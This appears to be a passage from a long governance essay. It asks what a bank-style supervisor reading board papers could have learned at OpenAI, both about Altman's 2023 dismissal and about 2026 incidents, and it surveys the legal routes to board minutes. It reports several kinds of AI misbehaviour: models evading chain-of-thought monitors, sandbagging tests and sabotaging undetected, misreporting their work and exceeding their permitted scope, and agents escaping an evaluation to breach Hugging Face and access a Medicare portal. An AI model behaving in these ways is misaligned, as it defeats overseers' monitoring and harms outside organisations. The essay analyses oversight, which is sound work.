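| Y Combinator, the start-up incubator Altman used to run, pushed him out for similar behaviour | Murati, relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another executive | Lightcap and Y Combinator |
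| Altman misrepresented Kwon's opinion about the safety board | Murati's screenshots | Kwon |
| Altman subtly retaliated after Murati gave him feedback | Murati's screenshots | Diane Yoon, who attended some of their meetings |
| Altman told Sutskever and the researcher Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run | Sutskever's own experience | Pachocki |

Paul Graham, a co-founder of Y Combinator, has denied the claim that it fired Altman. Sutskever did not check this claim with Lightcap, or speak to Kwon or Yoon about the claims attributed to them. "It didn't occur to me," he said. The memo suggested people the directors might want to talk to, but he did not recall discussing this with the directors. He told the lawyers that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

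In video testimony reported by Bloomberg, Murati herself said that Altman "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth. Isaac (2024), a New York Times reporter, wrote that she had approached the board with concerns in the weeks before the removal. Murati replied at the time that she had never gone to the board and had only answered directors who contacted her. Either way, she was willing to criticise Altman to people who could dismiss him, so an examiner interviewing senior executives in turn might well have heard the same complaints. Her written review suggests that she had also raised some of them with Altman.

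McCauley, a director since November 2018, told the court that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She described lies, resistance to oversight, complaints from senior leaders, and repeated crises that she attributed to Altman's behaviour. She also doubted whether the nonprofit's board had meaningful oversight of the company. Press accounts of her testimony do not specify when she lost trust in Altman. An interviewer could have established the date by asking her which of his statements she first found to be untrue.

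Toner likewise spoke of "a pattern of behavior" with no single cause. Shortly before the vote, she also had a dispute with Altman over an AI safety paper she co-authored in October 2023, which mentioned criticism of OpenAI's products. Altman asked to speak to her about it because he was worried about its contents while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Sutskever found the paper strange and close to inappropriate for a director, and remembered it as praising Anthropic. He discussed with Altman whether Toner should leave the board, and at one point supported her leaving.

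A supervisor would want to know about this dispute because a chief executive's attempt to remove a director who criticises the company is serious, but also because the dispute gave Toner a personal reason to distrust Altman. After the WilmerHale review, Altman said he should have handled a disagreement with a former director "with more grace and care", as quoted in Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024).

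### During the crisis

The four directors gave almost nobody notice. Fortune reported that they did not consult OpenAI's largest investors. WilmerHale later found that they had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. The directors' secrecy is understandable if they shared his fear that Altman would stop them. They might have been able to consult a supervisor safely, because she would have had a legal duty of confidentiality and no stake in the company. But she would have learned of the plan beforehand only if one of them had told her.

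It is unclear whether the directors recorded their evidence, their reasons or the vote. Press reports of the trial describe the memo, text messages, emails and Brockman's journal, but not minutes of the November meetings. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever when the board used to meet, he could not remember but said the information "can be determined", which suggests that some record exists. The parties may also have exchanged minutes that never became public. A supervisor would have asked for the minutes on 17 November and, if there were none, reported that as a finding.

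She would also have asked what the directors meant by "not consistently candid". They could have given her a list of dates, statements and contradicting documents, even if they did not want to publish it. Whether they had such a list is unknown. The memo was the closest thing to one, and its author had not checked most of it. WilmerHale concluded that the public statement accurately described the directors' decision and reasons, but this confirms only what the directors believed.

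Most of what is known about the merger talks with Anthropic comes from Sutskever's testimony. He testified that Toner told the other directors that weekend about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know which company had approached the other first. The directors then held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea, but he remembered the other directors as much more supportive, especially Toner. The talks ended very quickly, after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

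A routine review could not have found the merger talks in advance, because they did not begin until that weekend. Afterwards, an examiner would have interviewed everyone on the calls to find out whether the directors had considered any alternative to Altman before they dismissed him, or had only thought of the merger the next day.

In their letter, employees accused the directors of the same failure to support their allegations, of negotiating in bad faith and of being willing to destroy the company (Fortune, 2023). Murati and Sutskever both signed it. Sutskever told the trial that he had changed sides to try to save the company. Before the vote, he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

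An examiner could hardly have predicted that reaction. Asking employees whether they would resign over Altman's dismissal would have revealed that the board was planning it. But she could have asked much earlier to see the board's succession plan for the chief executive, as bank examiners have long done routinely. Murati was interim chief executive for a weekend before the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, an outsider. This suggests that the directors had no workable succession plan, or that it failed immediately.

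By Sutskever's account, executives told the directors that week that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. He recalled Toner answering that it would be consistent. A supervisor observing that meeting would have seen directors and executives disagree about whether the company's survival came first. If the question had occurred to her earlier, she could have raised it with them in a calmer month.

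OpenAI published the main terms of Altman's return. He and Brockman came back to the company but not, at first, to the board. D'Angelo stayed as a director, and Taylor and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. A committee of the board would oversee an independent review. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board, so OpenAI evidently did not think an outsider in the room would make meetings unworkable.

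Altman and Musk describe the negotiation very differently. Altman thanked the departing directors for working with him on a solution. Musk's 2024 complaint, reproduced in HackerNoon's *Microsoft's Shadow Looms Over OpenAI*, says that Altman and Microsoft forced most of the board out and replaced them with "compliant allies". That allegation is hard to reconcile with D'Angelo keeping his seat, since he had voted to dismiss Altman. An examiner could read the agreement in the board's papers, but she would have to interview both sides of the negotiation to learn who had proposed or vetoed each new director.

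### The findings, graded

| Finding | Tool | Earliest date | Visible in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside directors did not hear about ChatGPT in advance | Board packs compared with the release schedule | First review after 30 November 2022 | Routine papers |
| Altman owned the Startup Fund | Declared interests compared with the fund's documents | 2021 | Routine papers |
| Zilis's family tie to Musk, before she disclosed it | None | July 2022 | Not visible |
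| Releases without a safety board review | The safety board's records compared with release dates | Early 2023 | Routine papers |
| Whether Altman misled directors about GPT-4 Turbo | Interviews, checked against the safety board's rules | November 2023 | Interviews only |
| Sutskever's wish to remove Altman | Private interview | About November 2022 | Interviews only |
| Murati's complaints | Private interview, then her written review | By autumn 2023 | Interviews only |
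| The 52-page memo | Interview with its author or a recipient | Autumn 2023 | Interviews only |
| McCauley's loss of trust | Private interview | Unknown | Interviews only |
| The dispute over Toner's paper and her seat | Interviews with Toner and Altman | October 2023 | Interviews only |
| The plan to act without notice | Interview with one of the four directors | Shortly before 17 November | Interviews only |
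| No workable succession plan, if there was none | Board papers | Any earlier review | Routine papers |
| Gaps in the record of the decision, if there were any | Minutes and their drafts | 17 November | Routine papers |
| What "not consistently candid" referred to | Interviews and the memo | 17 November | Interviews only |
| The merger talks | Interviews with those on the calls | 18 or 19 November | Interviews only |
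| The scale of the staff revolt | None before the letter | 20 November | Not visible |
| The terms of Altman's return | The agreement and board resolutions | 21 November | Routine papers |

The board papers would mainly have shown that outside directors were poorly informed. Almost all the reasons they stopped trusting Altman would have emerged only in interviews. An examiner who read only documents might have told OpenAI in 2023 to send its directors better papers, and still been surprised when the board fired Altman that November.

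### The WilmerHale review

WilmerHale's review was the closest thing to a supervisory examination that OpenAI has had, though the company commissioned it and it came after the events of November 2023. The lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors, executives and the old board's advisers. They reported to a committee of two new directors, Taylor and Summers. Sutskever, whom they interviewed, knew of no reason to doubt either man's independence, but said he was too removed from the review to judge its integrity.

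OpenAI published a summary of WilmerHale's review in March 2024. WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman caused his removal. It found that the directors did not act out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors and customers. They expected the removal to ease management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. WilmerHale concluded that the directors acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The new board then expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman.

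This last finding doesn't rule out that the directors were free to dismiss Altman, as boards usually are, even if they weren't obliged to. OpenAI's summary leaves out whether he misled them, and about what, although that was their stated reason for dismissing him. Toner and McCauley replied that they had told the investigators that deception and resistance to oversight "should be unacceptable".

The finding about safety is barely compatible with Toner's later testimony. She complained that directors could not rely on what Altman told them, including about safety, but she did not claim that a dangerous model had prompted the vote. Yet a reader of the summary could easily conclude that safety had nothing to do with the vote.

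Accounts differ on whether WilmerHale wrote a report. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) says the lawyers submitted one and OpenAI published only a summary. Tech Brew, drawing on a New Yorker investigation, says the inquiry produced no written report. OpenAI mentions only several briefings to the committee. On this evidence, there was probably no full written report, and none is public. By contrast, outsiders can read the letter in which supervisors criticised Silicon Valley Bank's board.

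### Would it have made a difference?

More information might have changed very little. By November 2023, the four directors already believed that Altman had misled them, and they used their legal power to dismiss him. They lost because employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and the directors had no comparably powerful allies. A supervisor's file would not have changed any of this, particularly if confidentiality rules like those in banking had stopped the directors from showing it to staff.

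The behaviour of Murati and Sutskever supports this view. They had supplied most of the evidence against Altman, yet both signed the letter calling for his return. Sutskever said he signed so that the company would survive, and more evidence about Altman's candour would not have addressed that concern. Employees who had never seen the evidence would presumably have been even harder to persuade.

But the objection is mainly about the days after the vote, and a supervisor could have helped more in the year before it, when the claims were still untested. If she had interviewed Sutskever, Murati, Kwon and Yoon separately in the first half of 2023, she would have had dated notes from before anyone asked Sutskever for a memo. Those notes would have been better evidence than a memo written by someone who wanted Altman dismissed. She could also have put the claims to Altman, which the directors never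 did.

If the claims had held up, the directors could have demanded less than Altman's departure, such as written notice of every release, a register of his outside interests and direct access to the safety board's records. They would not have needed the support of 500 employees for any of these. If he had refused, they could have cited a specific refusal. If the claims had turned out to be exaggerated or false, they might have avoided dismissing him over them. I therefore think earlier scrutiny could have improved the board's decision, even if the board would still have lost the dispute that followed.

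This depends on a supervisor acting promptly on what she heard, and Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors took many months to act on better-documented findings. It also depends on executives talking to her. Sutskever answered questions in 2025 because a lawsuit required him to, two years after the events and after he had left the company. In early 2023 he might have thought it too dangerous to talk to a supervisor.

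Nearly every item on the list is easier to spot in hindsight. An examiner in January 2023 would not have known that ChatGPT's launch would become the standard example of an uninformed board. She would probably have spent her time on Microsoft's $10 billion investment, which the directors were being asked to approve and which looked far more important. She might have reached the Startup Fund eventually, because checking directors' interests is routine. She would have had little reason to single out the safety board's list of approvals.

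The supervisor would also have had to judge how serious the complaints were. Executives at many companies think their chief executive plays colleagues off against each other, and most of those companies do not have a crisis. There is little comparable testimony about the chief executives of other AI companies, so it is still hard to say how unusual the complaints at OpenAI were.

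## What would board records show about the AI incidents and release decisions of 2026?

The trial that revealed so much about November 2023 ended in May 2026, before most of the year's main incidents and release decisions, so its witnesses could not testify about them. The public facts about these events mostly raise questions about what directors knew and decided. A supervisor with a bank examiner's powers could answer most of those questions from a specific document or interview.

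In court testimony that Not For Private Gain quotes, Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, said the committee had formally requested a delay to models twice. He said it had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back.

This is the best public evidence that the committee uses its power. But Kolter's quoted testimony omits the models, dates and reasons, as well as the number of releases the committee let through. An examiner could find the two requests in the minutes and check what management changed before the committee reviewed each model again. If management changed nothing, the delay achieved much less.

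### The release of GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its next model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, this means Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. No earlier OpenAI model had reached this level. The company said its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", and it released Astra two days later.

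The announcement uses "we" throughout and does not mention the board or the committee. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary published with the model, does not mention them either. It remains unclear what the committee saw before the release, and whether it approved the release or merely did not stop it.

The committee should at least have received a report on Astra. In 2024, OpenAI said that the committee and the full board had reviewed the safety assessment of o1, an earlier model, and would keep receiving reports on the technical assessments of later ones. An examiner would first check the date of any such report, because one that arrived on 2 September would have given part-time directors one day to read it.

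She would then compare the report with what OpenAI's researchers knew, particularly about a weakness in the company's monitoring. OpenAI runs automatic monitors over a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, to catch misbehaviour. The *Safety overview* reported that Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to write anything incriminating there. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection and sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. The post of 1 September had presented these monitors as a second layer of protection and had not mentioned that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol.

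Most of the other results were good. In one test based on the Hugging Face breach, Sol targeted the surrounding security systems in 56% of runs and Astra in none. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. A director who had read about the monitors might have asked how much of that drop came from better behaviour and how much from monitors that could detect less. If the minutes don't record that question, the examiner could ask Kolter whether anyone raised it.

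The committee may also have lacked a written standard. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI last updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and that the framework promised a further update before any model became Critical. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical without making that update, though it had said on 18 August that one was coming. Under the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient. A reviewer would need to compare the group's recommendation on Astra, including any disagreement among its members, with the committee's papers.

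In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described how the company had slowed some of its work to strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August. The committee's remit covers development as well as release, so there should be a record of whether it approved the restart, heard about it in advance or learned of it afterwards.

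To interpret any of this, the examiner would need the contract that defines the committee's power, which OpenAI has not published. It would show whether the committee must approve each release or may only block one. She would also ask who helps the directors read the evidence. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation has any staff to support oversight of the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in May that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization". If the committee has no analysts of its own, it relies on evidence from the people whose work it is judging.

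### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had behaved more deceptively in tests than its predecessor, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. It sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do.

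Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, gave the reasons publicly. Jain works for management, and Rai's account does not mention the committee. These facts fit several sequences of events, each of which would leave different evidence.

| Possible sequence | Evidence it would leave |
|---|---|
| Executives dropped the model and told the committee afterwards | An executive decision dated before any committee paper |
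| The committee refused the release | A proposal in the board pack, and a refusal in the minutes |
| The committee asked for more evidence and management gave up | A request in the minutes, and a proposal that never came back |
| Management expected a refusal and never asked | Nothing in the minutes; perhaps emails, or an interview with Jain |

The last of these would make an effective committee look idle. In the first, management deserves the credit, and an observer would learn little about what the directors would have done if the executives had wanted to go ahead.

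The examiner would also want to know what "the bar" was. OpenAI had praised the original Astra on 1 September for staying within its authorised scope, and four weeks later rejected its successor partly for failing to do so. If both models took the same tests, she could compare their scores to see where the bar fell. If somebody wrote the bar down before the results came in, directors could check whether management had kept to it. A bar that management set afterwards might still be right, but the directors would have had to take that on trust.

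### The breach of Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped an internal security evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had been exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most of this timeline comes from Not For Private Gain, which compiled it from OpenAI's reports and press coverage.

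| Date in 2026 | What happened | What an examiner would ask for |
|---|---|---|
| From 12 May | Agents exchange messages; a team notices that month but misses the significance | Any report that left the team |
| 27 June | Staff link suspicious activity to the evaluation, but advise that stopping it "was not required" | The advice, and who received it |
| 4 July | Agents crash an internal server | The incident report |
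| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations | The name of whoever approved this |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | The first internal alert |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | Messages to directors that week |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible | The committee's minutes |

OpenAI has said the committee would oversee its investigation, so the committee presumably knew by late July. The public doesn't know whether it had heard anything before the attack. The incident log and Kolter's messages should establish when he first heard. The minutes should show what the directors asked, and interviews could fill any gaps.

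If the directors heard nothing until the third week of July, that would not prove that anyone hid the problem from them. The staff closest to it had misread it too, and a committee of part-time directors can't follow every server crash. It would be fairer to check whether OpenAI had a rule about which incidents must go to the committee, and whether the events of 27 June and 4 July met it. If there was no such rule, a reviewer would report that as a finding.

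The restart on 7 July matters most because a director could still have changed the outcome then. If the committee knew about the crash, the examiner would look for any questions its members asked about the cause and whether the repair had been tested. She would also check what directors had previously read about monitoring. OpenAI had publicly stressed the importance of monitoring its internal systems, but it later acknowledged that its chain-of-thought monitors did not run on these evaluations. A board pack from the spring might have described the monitoring without listing what the monitoring did not cover.

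Three interviews would be especially useful to an examiner. OpenAI's head of safety systems at the time announced his departure days before the attack. The departure and the attack may be unrelated, but an examiner would normally want to talk to a departing risk chief. David Vélez and Robin Vince joined OpenAI's boards on 21 July, the day of the company's disclosure. The examiner could ask each what he had learned about the breach before he accepted.

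*OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian report by Сизов (2026), states that Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents by 11 September and that OpenAI did not reply when TechCrunch asked for his view. A chair may have good reasons to stay silent in public during an investigation, but they would not apply to questions from a supervisor, who would have to keep his answers confidential.

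### The Australian Medicare portal

An experimental OpenAI model also accessed an Australian health system database, as Rai mentions. The system was a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the model accessed it on 18 June. OpenAI learned of the access in August, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September, twelve weeks after it happened.

Those twelve weeks consist of two delays. The first lasted until some day in August, because nobody at OpenAI had recognised what the model had done, so the directors could hardly have known. The second lasted between 10 and 40 days, depending on when in August OpenAI found out. During the second delay the company knew what the model had done and the government did not, and the question for the board is whether any director also knew.

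The incident record should show exactly which day the incident was discovered and who was told, and drafts of the notice to Australia would show when OpenAI began preparing it. The examiner would look for the incident in the committee's papers for August and early September, then ask the general counsel who decided when to notify. A delay of this length could have ordinary reasons, such as confirming that the access was real or establishing what the model had seen. A director who knew of the incident could have asked for those reasons and a deadline. Minutes recording that exchange would count in the committee's favour, even if the deadline slipped.

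OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, after it had learned of the Medicare access and a week before the Australian government learned of it. The committee was responsible for judging whether the company could keep its models under control, so an examiner would check whether the release papers mentioned the Medicare access. If they didn't, she would ask whether the people who wrote them knew about it, since a separate team may have handled the incident.

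### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company commits to as its models become more capable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

This was a policy decision, so the record should be clearer than for an incident. Under the October 2024 version of the policy, the board approves changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors. If the same rule applied in February, the board should have recorded a vote in its minutes, and the Trust should have some record of the consultation. The dates on the drafts would show whether the board and the Trust exchanged drafts for weeks or just spoke by telephone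 the evening before the vote.

An examiner would ask whether the directors and trustees voted on the whole document, with the pledge as one deletion among many, or debated the pledge separately. She would check whether the covering paper stated plainly that the pledge was being removed and gave the best argument for keeping it. She would also look for alternatives, because the Israeli boards almost never had more than one proposal before them. Anthropic's directors might have wanted to consider a narrower pledge, for instance.

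If Anthropic records votes by name, the minutes should show who voted against the change. Doubts held by someone who voted for it anyway would probably come out only in an interview. The most useful people to interview would be the trustees and the directors they elected, because their role is to put the company's mission ahead of its investors. A unanimous vote would be reassuring if it followed two meetings of argument, but not if the directors had received the paper that morning. A press statement announcing unanimous approval would not show which had happened.

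By the end of July, Anthropic's own models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined other industry leaders in calling for slower AI development. He could support a joint slowdown and still oppose Anthropic pausing alone, and that may have been the reasoning in February. An examiner could check the minutes from August onwards to see whether the directors reconsidered the question.

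### The dismissed researchers' letter

A committee that depends on management for its information can still hear from employees who disagree. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. On 8 October they published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter addressed to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They asked OpenAI to embed the outside safety auditors it had promised in September, to stop making its models harder to monitor, and to let its researchers talk openly with outside safety organisations.

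Korbak had investigated why Astra-class models were harder to monitor, and he was the main technical contact for METR, an outside organisation that examined the Hugging Face breach. Balesni worked on the same investigation. If the committee was overseeing it, as OpenAI had said, an examiner would want to know whether the committee learned in advance that the company would dismiss two people involved in it.

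OpenAI and the three researchers it fired disagree about the reasons. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it was because of how he had communicated with METR, as reported in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings about monitoring. Balesni says he stayed within the company's norms and removed sensitive details before sharing material. Wang says she accidentally opened a sensitive email in an executive's inbox after the IT department failed to remove her access, and reported it within minutes.

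OpenAI said on 1 October that the three fired researchers had mishandled sensitive information, according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports the company's fuller reply of 9 October. OpenAI said its investigation had found a serious breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter", and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It agreed that the whole industry needs to commit to keeping models monitorable, and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

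Neither account should be taken as proved, because the researchers have reputations to protect and OpenAI has to justify its decision. OpenAI's investigation file would be the main evidence. An examiner could check whether it contains written policies, dates and specific disclosures, and whether the researchers had a chance to respond. The researchers say they had no chance to answer one allegation, about a shared "board-level memo". That phrase suggests the dispute may involve the board's own papers, in which case the directors would have been interested parties.

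Korbak and colleagues also write that Balesni's outside work took place "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite". A supervisor could ask those directors whether it did. If they confirm it, at least one employee below the top level had been speaking directly to the board, which is what bank supervisors want. The supervisor would then ask what the directors did when they learned that Balesni was leaving, and whether other researchers have contacted them since. The letter says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. A fall in such contacts after October would support that claim, though people also stop contacting directors when they have nothing to report.

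Finally, she would trace the letter. She would check a log of correspondence to see whether it reached every member of the committee, and later minutes to see whether the committee discussed it, asked for the investigation file or replied. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees had already signed a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*, which should also be in the directors' papers.

### Christiano and the observer's seat

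Paul Christiano, who joined the committee in September, led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and can read technical evidence without management's help. In his statement on joining, he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He did not think any part of the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and he said that his joining was not an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices.

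He joined about a week after Astra's release and was on the committee when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. An examiner could compare the questions in the minutes before and after he joined, and check whether management's papers became more technical. He would not account for all of the difference, since the committee had also just been through the Hugging Face investigation.

Christiano and Kolter vote on the Foundation's board but are non-voting observers on the board of the company, OpenAI Group. The other Foundation directors sat on both boards. OpenAI had promised the state attorneys general that, within a year of the restructuring, a second director would serve only on the Foundation's board, and Christiano's appointment appears to meet that promise. As observers, he and Kolter can hear the company's directors discuss money and deadlines, then use what they learn on a committee that can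 stop a release. Attendance lists and the board pack's distribution list would show whether they actually hear those discussions or have to leave for the difficult items.

Microsoft gained an observer on OpenAI's board after November 2023 and gave up the seat in July 2024, while competition authorities were looking at the two companies' relationship. The observer represented a large investor and could report back to it, but had no vote on any OpenAI body. Microsoft's influence came from its money and computing power. An official observing a meeting would have no commercial stake, like Christiano, and no vote, like Microsoft's observer.

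Christiano is also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models for the US government, but he does not observe OpenAI on the government's behalf. The OpenAI Foundation says that in his government role he will recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This makes his position less awkward than that of the Reserve Bank of India's nominees on bank boards, but the agency loses his help with evaluations, including those of other companies' models. The announcement does not mention any recusal on the OpenAI side, for example when its committee discusses the company's dealings with the agency, and an examiner would ask to see one in writing.

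Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023, told The Verge's podcast Decoder in November 2026 that she would "of course" make the same decision again, according to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026). Asked whether Altman could be trusted, she said her position was clear, but that we are in a bad way if our hopes depend on one person being trustworthy. Her argument also applies to good directors. If the committee asks sharper questions only because Christiano is there, it could stop asking them when he leaves.

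### Google, Meta and xAI

The public knows even less about how directors at the other large developers discuss AI safety. Alphabet, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI keep their minutes private, and none has a counterpart to Kolter, whose testimony at least confirmed that a committee had delayed some models.

Not For Private Gain notes that a Meta model also got into another organisation's systems during testing. As with Hugging Face, an examiner could ask when the directors heard and from whom. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, has spoken of being in the foothills of the singularity, the hypothetical point at which AI surpasses humans. Infobae reports that Toner quoted the remark as an example of how strange the industry's ambitions sound to outsiders. An examiner could check whether Alphabet's board packs describe the same expectation, and what the directors have asked management to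 do in case he is right.

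## Who could demand an AI company's board papers?

No official can routinely read an American AI company's board minutes the way a bank examiner reads a bank's. Various people can obtain some board papers, but most need a specific reason to ask, and several can ask only after something has gone wrong. Among the large developers, OpenAI is the most exposed to such demands, because a charity controls it and attorneys general can investigate charities.

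Few of the relevant laws mention board papers, so the third column of this table often gives what someone could argue for under a more general power.

| Route | Who can use it | What it could obtain | Before harm? | Used for board papers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity law | Attorneys general of California and Delaware | The OpenAI Foundation's papers; testimony | Yes | Probably, before the 2025 restructuring |
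| EU AI Act | European Commission | Information needed to check compliance | Yes | Not publicly |
| California's SB 53 | State emergency office and attorney general | Incident reports and risk summaries | Partly | It gives no routine right to them |
| New York's RAISE Act | Department of Financial Services | Filings and incident reports | Partly | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Auditors | Evidence of compliance | Yes | Audits start in 2028 |
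| Federal investigation | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Documents, written answers, testimony | Possible | Unknown |
| Congressional inquiry | Committees | Whatever a subpoena covers | Possible, but rare | Not publicly |
| Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law | Stockholders | Minutes and some board packs | Rarely | Often, at other companies |
| Discovery in a lawsuit | The parties | Relevant documents; testimony | Rarely | Possibly, in Musk's case |
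| White House accord | An outside auditor | Depends on the auditor's terms | Yes | No sign of it |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside researchers | Models, data and some staff | Yes | No sign of it |

None of these routes lets an official attend board meetings. Attorneys general, the FTC, Congress and litigants can make directors testify, but a director under oath with a lawyer beside her will probably volunteer less than one who talks to a supervisor in private.

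### Attorneys general and the OpenAI Foundation

California's attorney general may investigate whether a charitable corporation is carrying out its purposes. The state's Government Code lets the attorney general order people to answer questions under oath and produce papers, even without suspecting a crime. The OpenAI Foundation's stated purpose is to ensure that advanced AI benefits humanity, and the committee that can stop a release belongs to the Foundation. The attorney general could therefore argue that the committee's papers on GPT-6 Astra show whether the Foundation is carrying out its purpose.

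Delaware's attorney general also oversees the Foundation, which is a Delaware corporation. Both offices examined OpenAI's restructuring for about a year before reaching the agreements of October 2025, and they presumably saw board documents during that review. The agreements provide for the committee's powers, an observer seat on the company's board for the committee's chair, and notice of significant changes in governance. These terms strengthen oversight by directors, but an attorney general would probably still have to rely on charity law to see the committee's minutes regularly.

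This is the closest existing power to a bank supervisor's access, but neither office has a standing team of examiners for AI. Charity law is also of little use for Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI, because no charity controls them.

### The AI laws

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission the broadest power to request information of any AI-specific law. The Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, and the Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026. Under Article 91, it can ask a provider for the documentation the Act requires and for any other information it needs to assess compliance. It can fine a provider that gives incorrect or misleading answers.

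Article 92 allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access that can include source code. The office can use this power when the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a serious risk across the EU. Neither article mentions minutes, interviews with directors or attendance at meetings.

Board papers might still become relevant through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way for companies to show they comply with the Act. Under its safety chapter, a company should assign oversight of serious risks to its board or another suitable independent body. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

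Suppose OpenAI told the Commission that its Safety and Security Committee did this job. The Commission could reply that it cannot check the claim without the committee's minutes. OpenAI could offer the committee's charter and a list of its meetings instead, and argue that nothing more was necessary. The Commission would have a respectable argument that the minutes were "necessary", but a bank examiner would not have to show that to get them.

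California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on publication. Large developers must publish a safety framework that covers their internal governance. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and send it summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The law does not let the office inspect board minutes to check whether the governance works.

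It does, however, create a new kind of board paper. Large developers must give safety staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting serious dangers. At least once a quarter, they must share these reports and the company's responses with officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses. A supervisor would want to read these quarterly papers first, because they give directors information from below top management. Under current law, California's attorney general could probably get them only when investigating a violation.

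California legislators proposed two more indirect routes in 2025. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state designate private bodies to certify developers' safety practices. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules on conflicts of interest. Certifiers might have asked for board papers as a condition of certification, and auditors might have asked for them as evidence, but neither bill was written to give a public official access to them.

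New York's RAISE Act also focuses on safety frameworks and incident reports, and does not mention board minutes. But its oversight office is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and already employs people who know how to read board papers. New York could draw on that expertise if it later decided to examine AI boards.

In Illinois, SB 315 requires audits from 2028. If a company's safety framework gives its board a role, an auditor checking the framework has a good reason to ask for the board's minutes. But an auditor has less freedom than a supervisor to follow up something unexpected, such as a director's sudden resignation.

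### Federal investigators and Congress

The FTC, which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, can demand documents and testimony in an investigation. Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, it can also order companies to answer questions for a study, even if it doesn't suspect them of wrongdoing. In January 2024 it sent such orders to five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, about partnerships between AI developers and cloud providers. It asked about governance or oversight rights and the topics of regular meetings between the partners. The FTC could use a similar order to ask what directors heard about safety before each release. But a study ends with a report, so the FTC would have to keep issuing orders to learn whether a board had improved.

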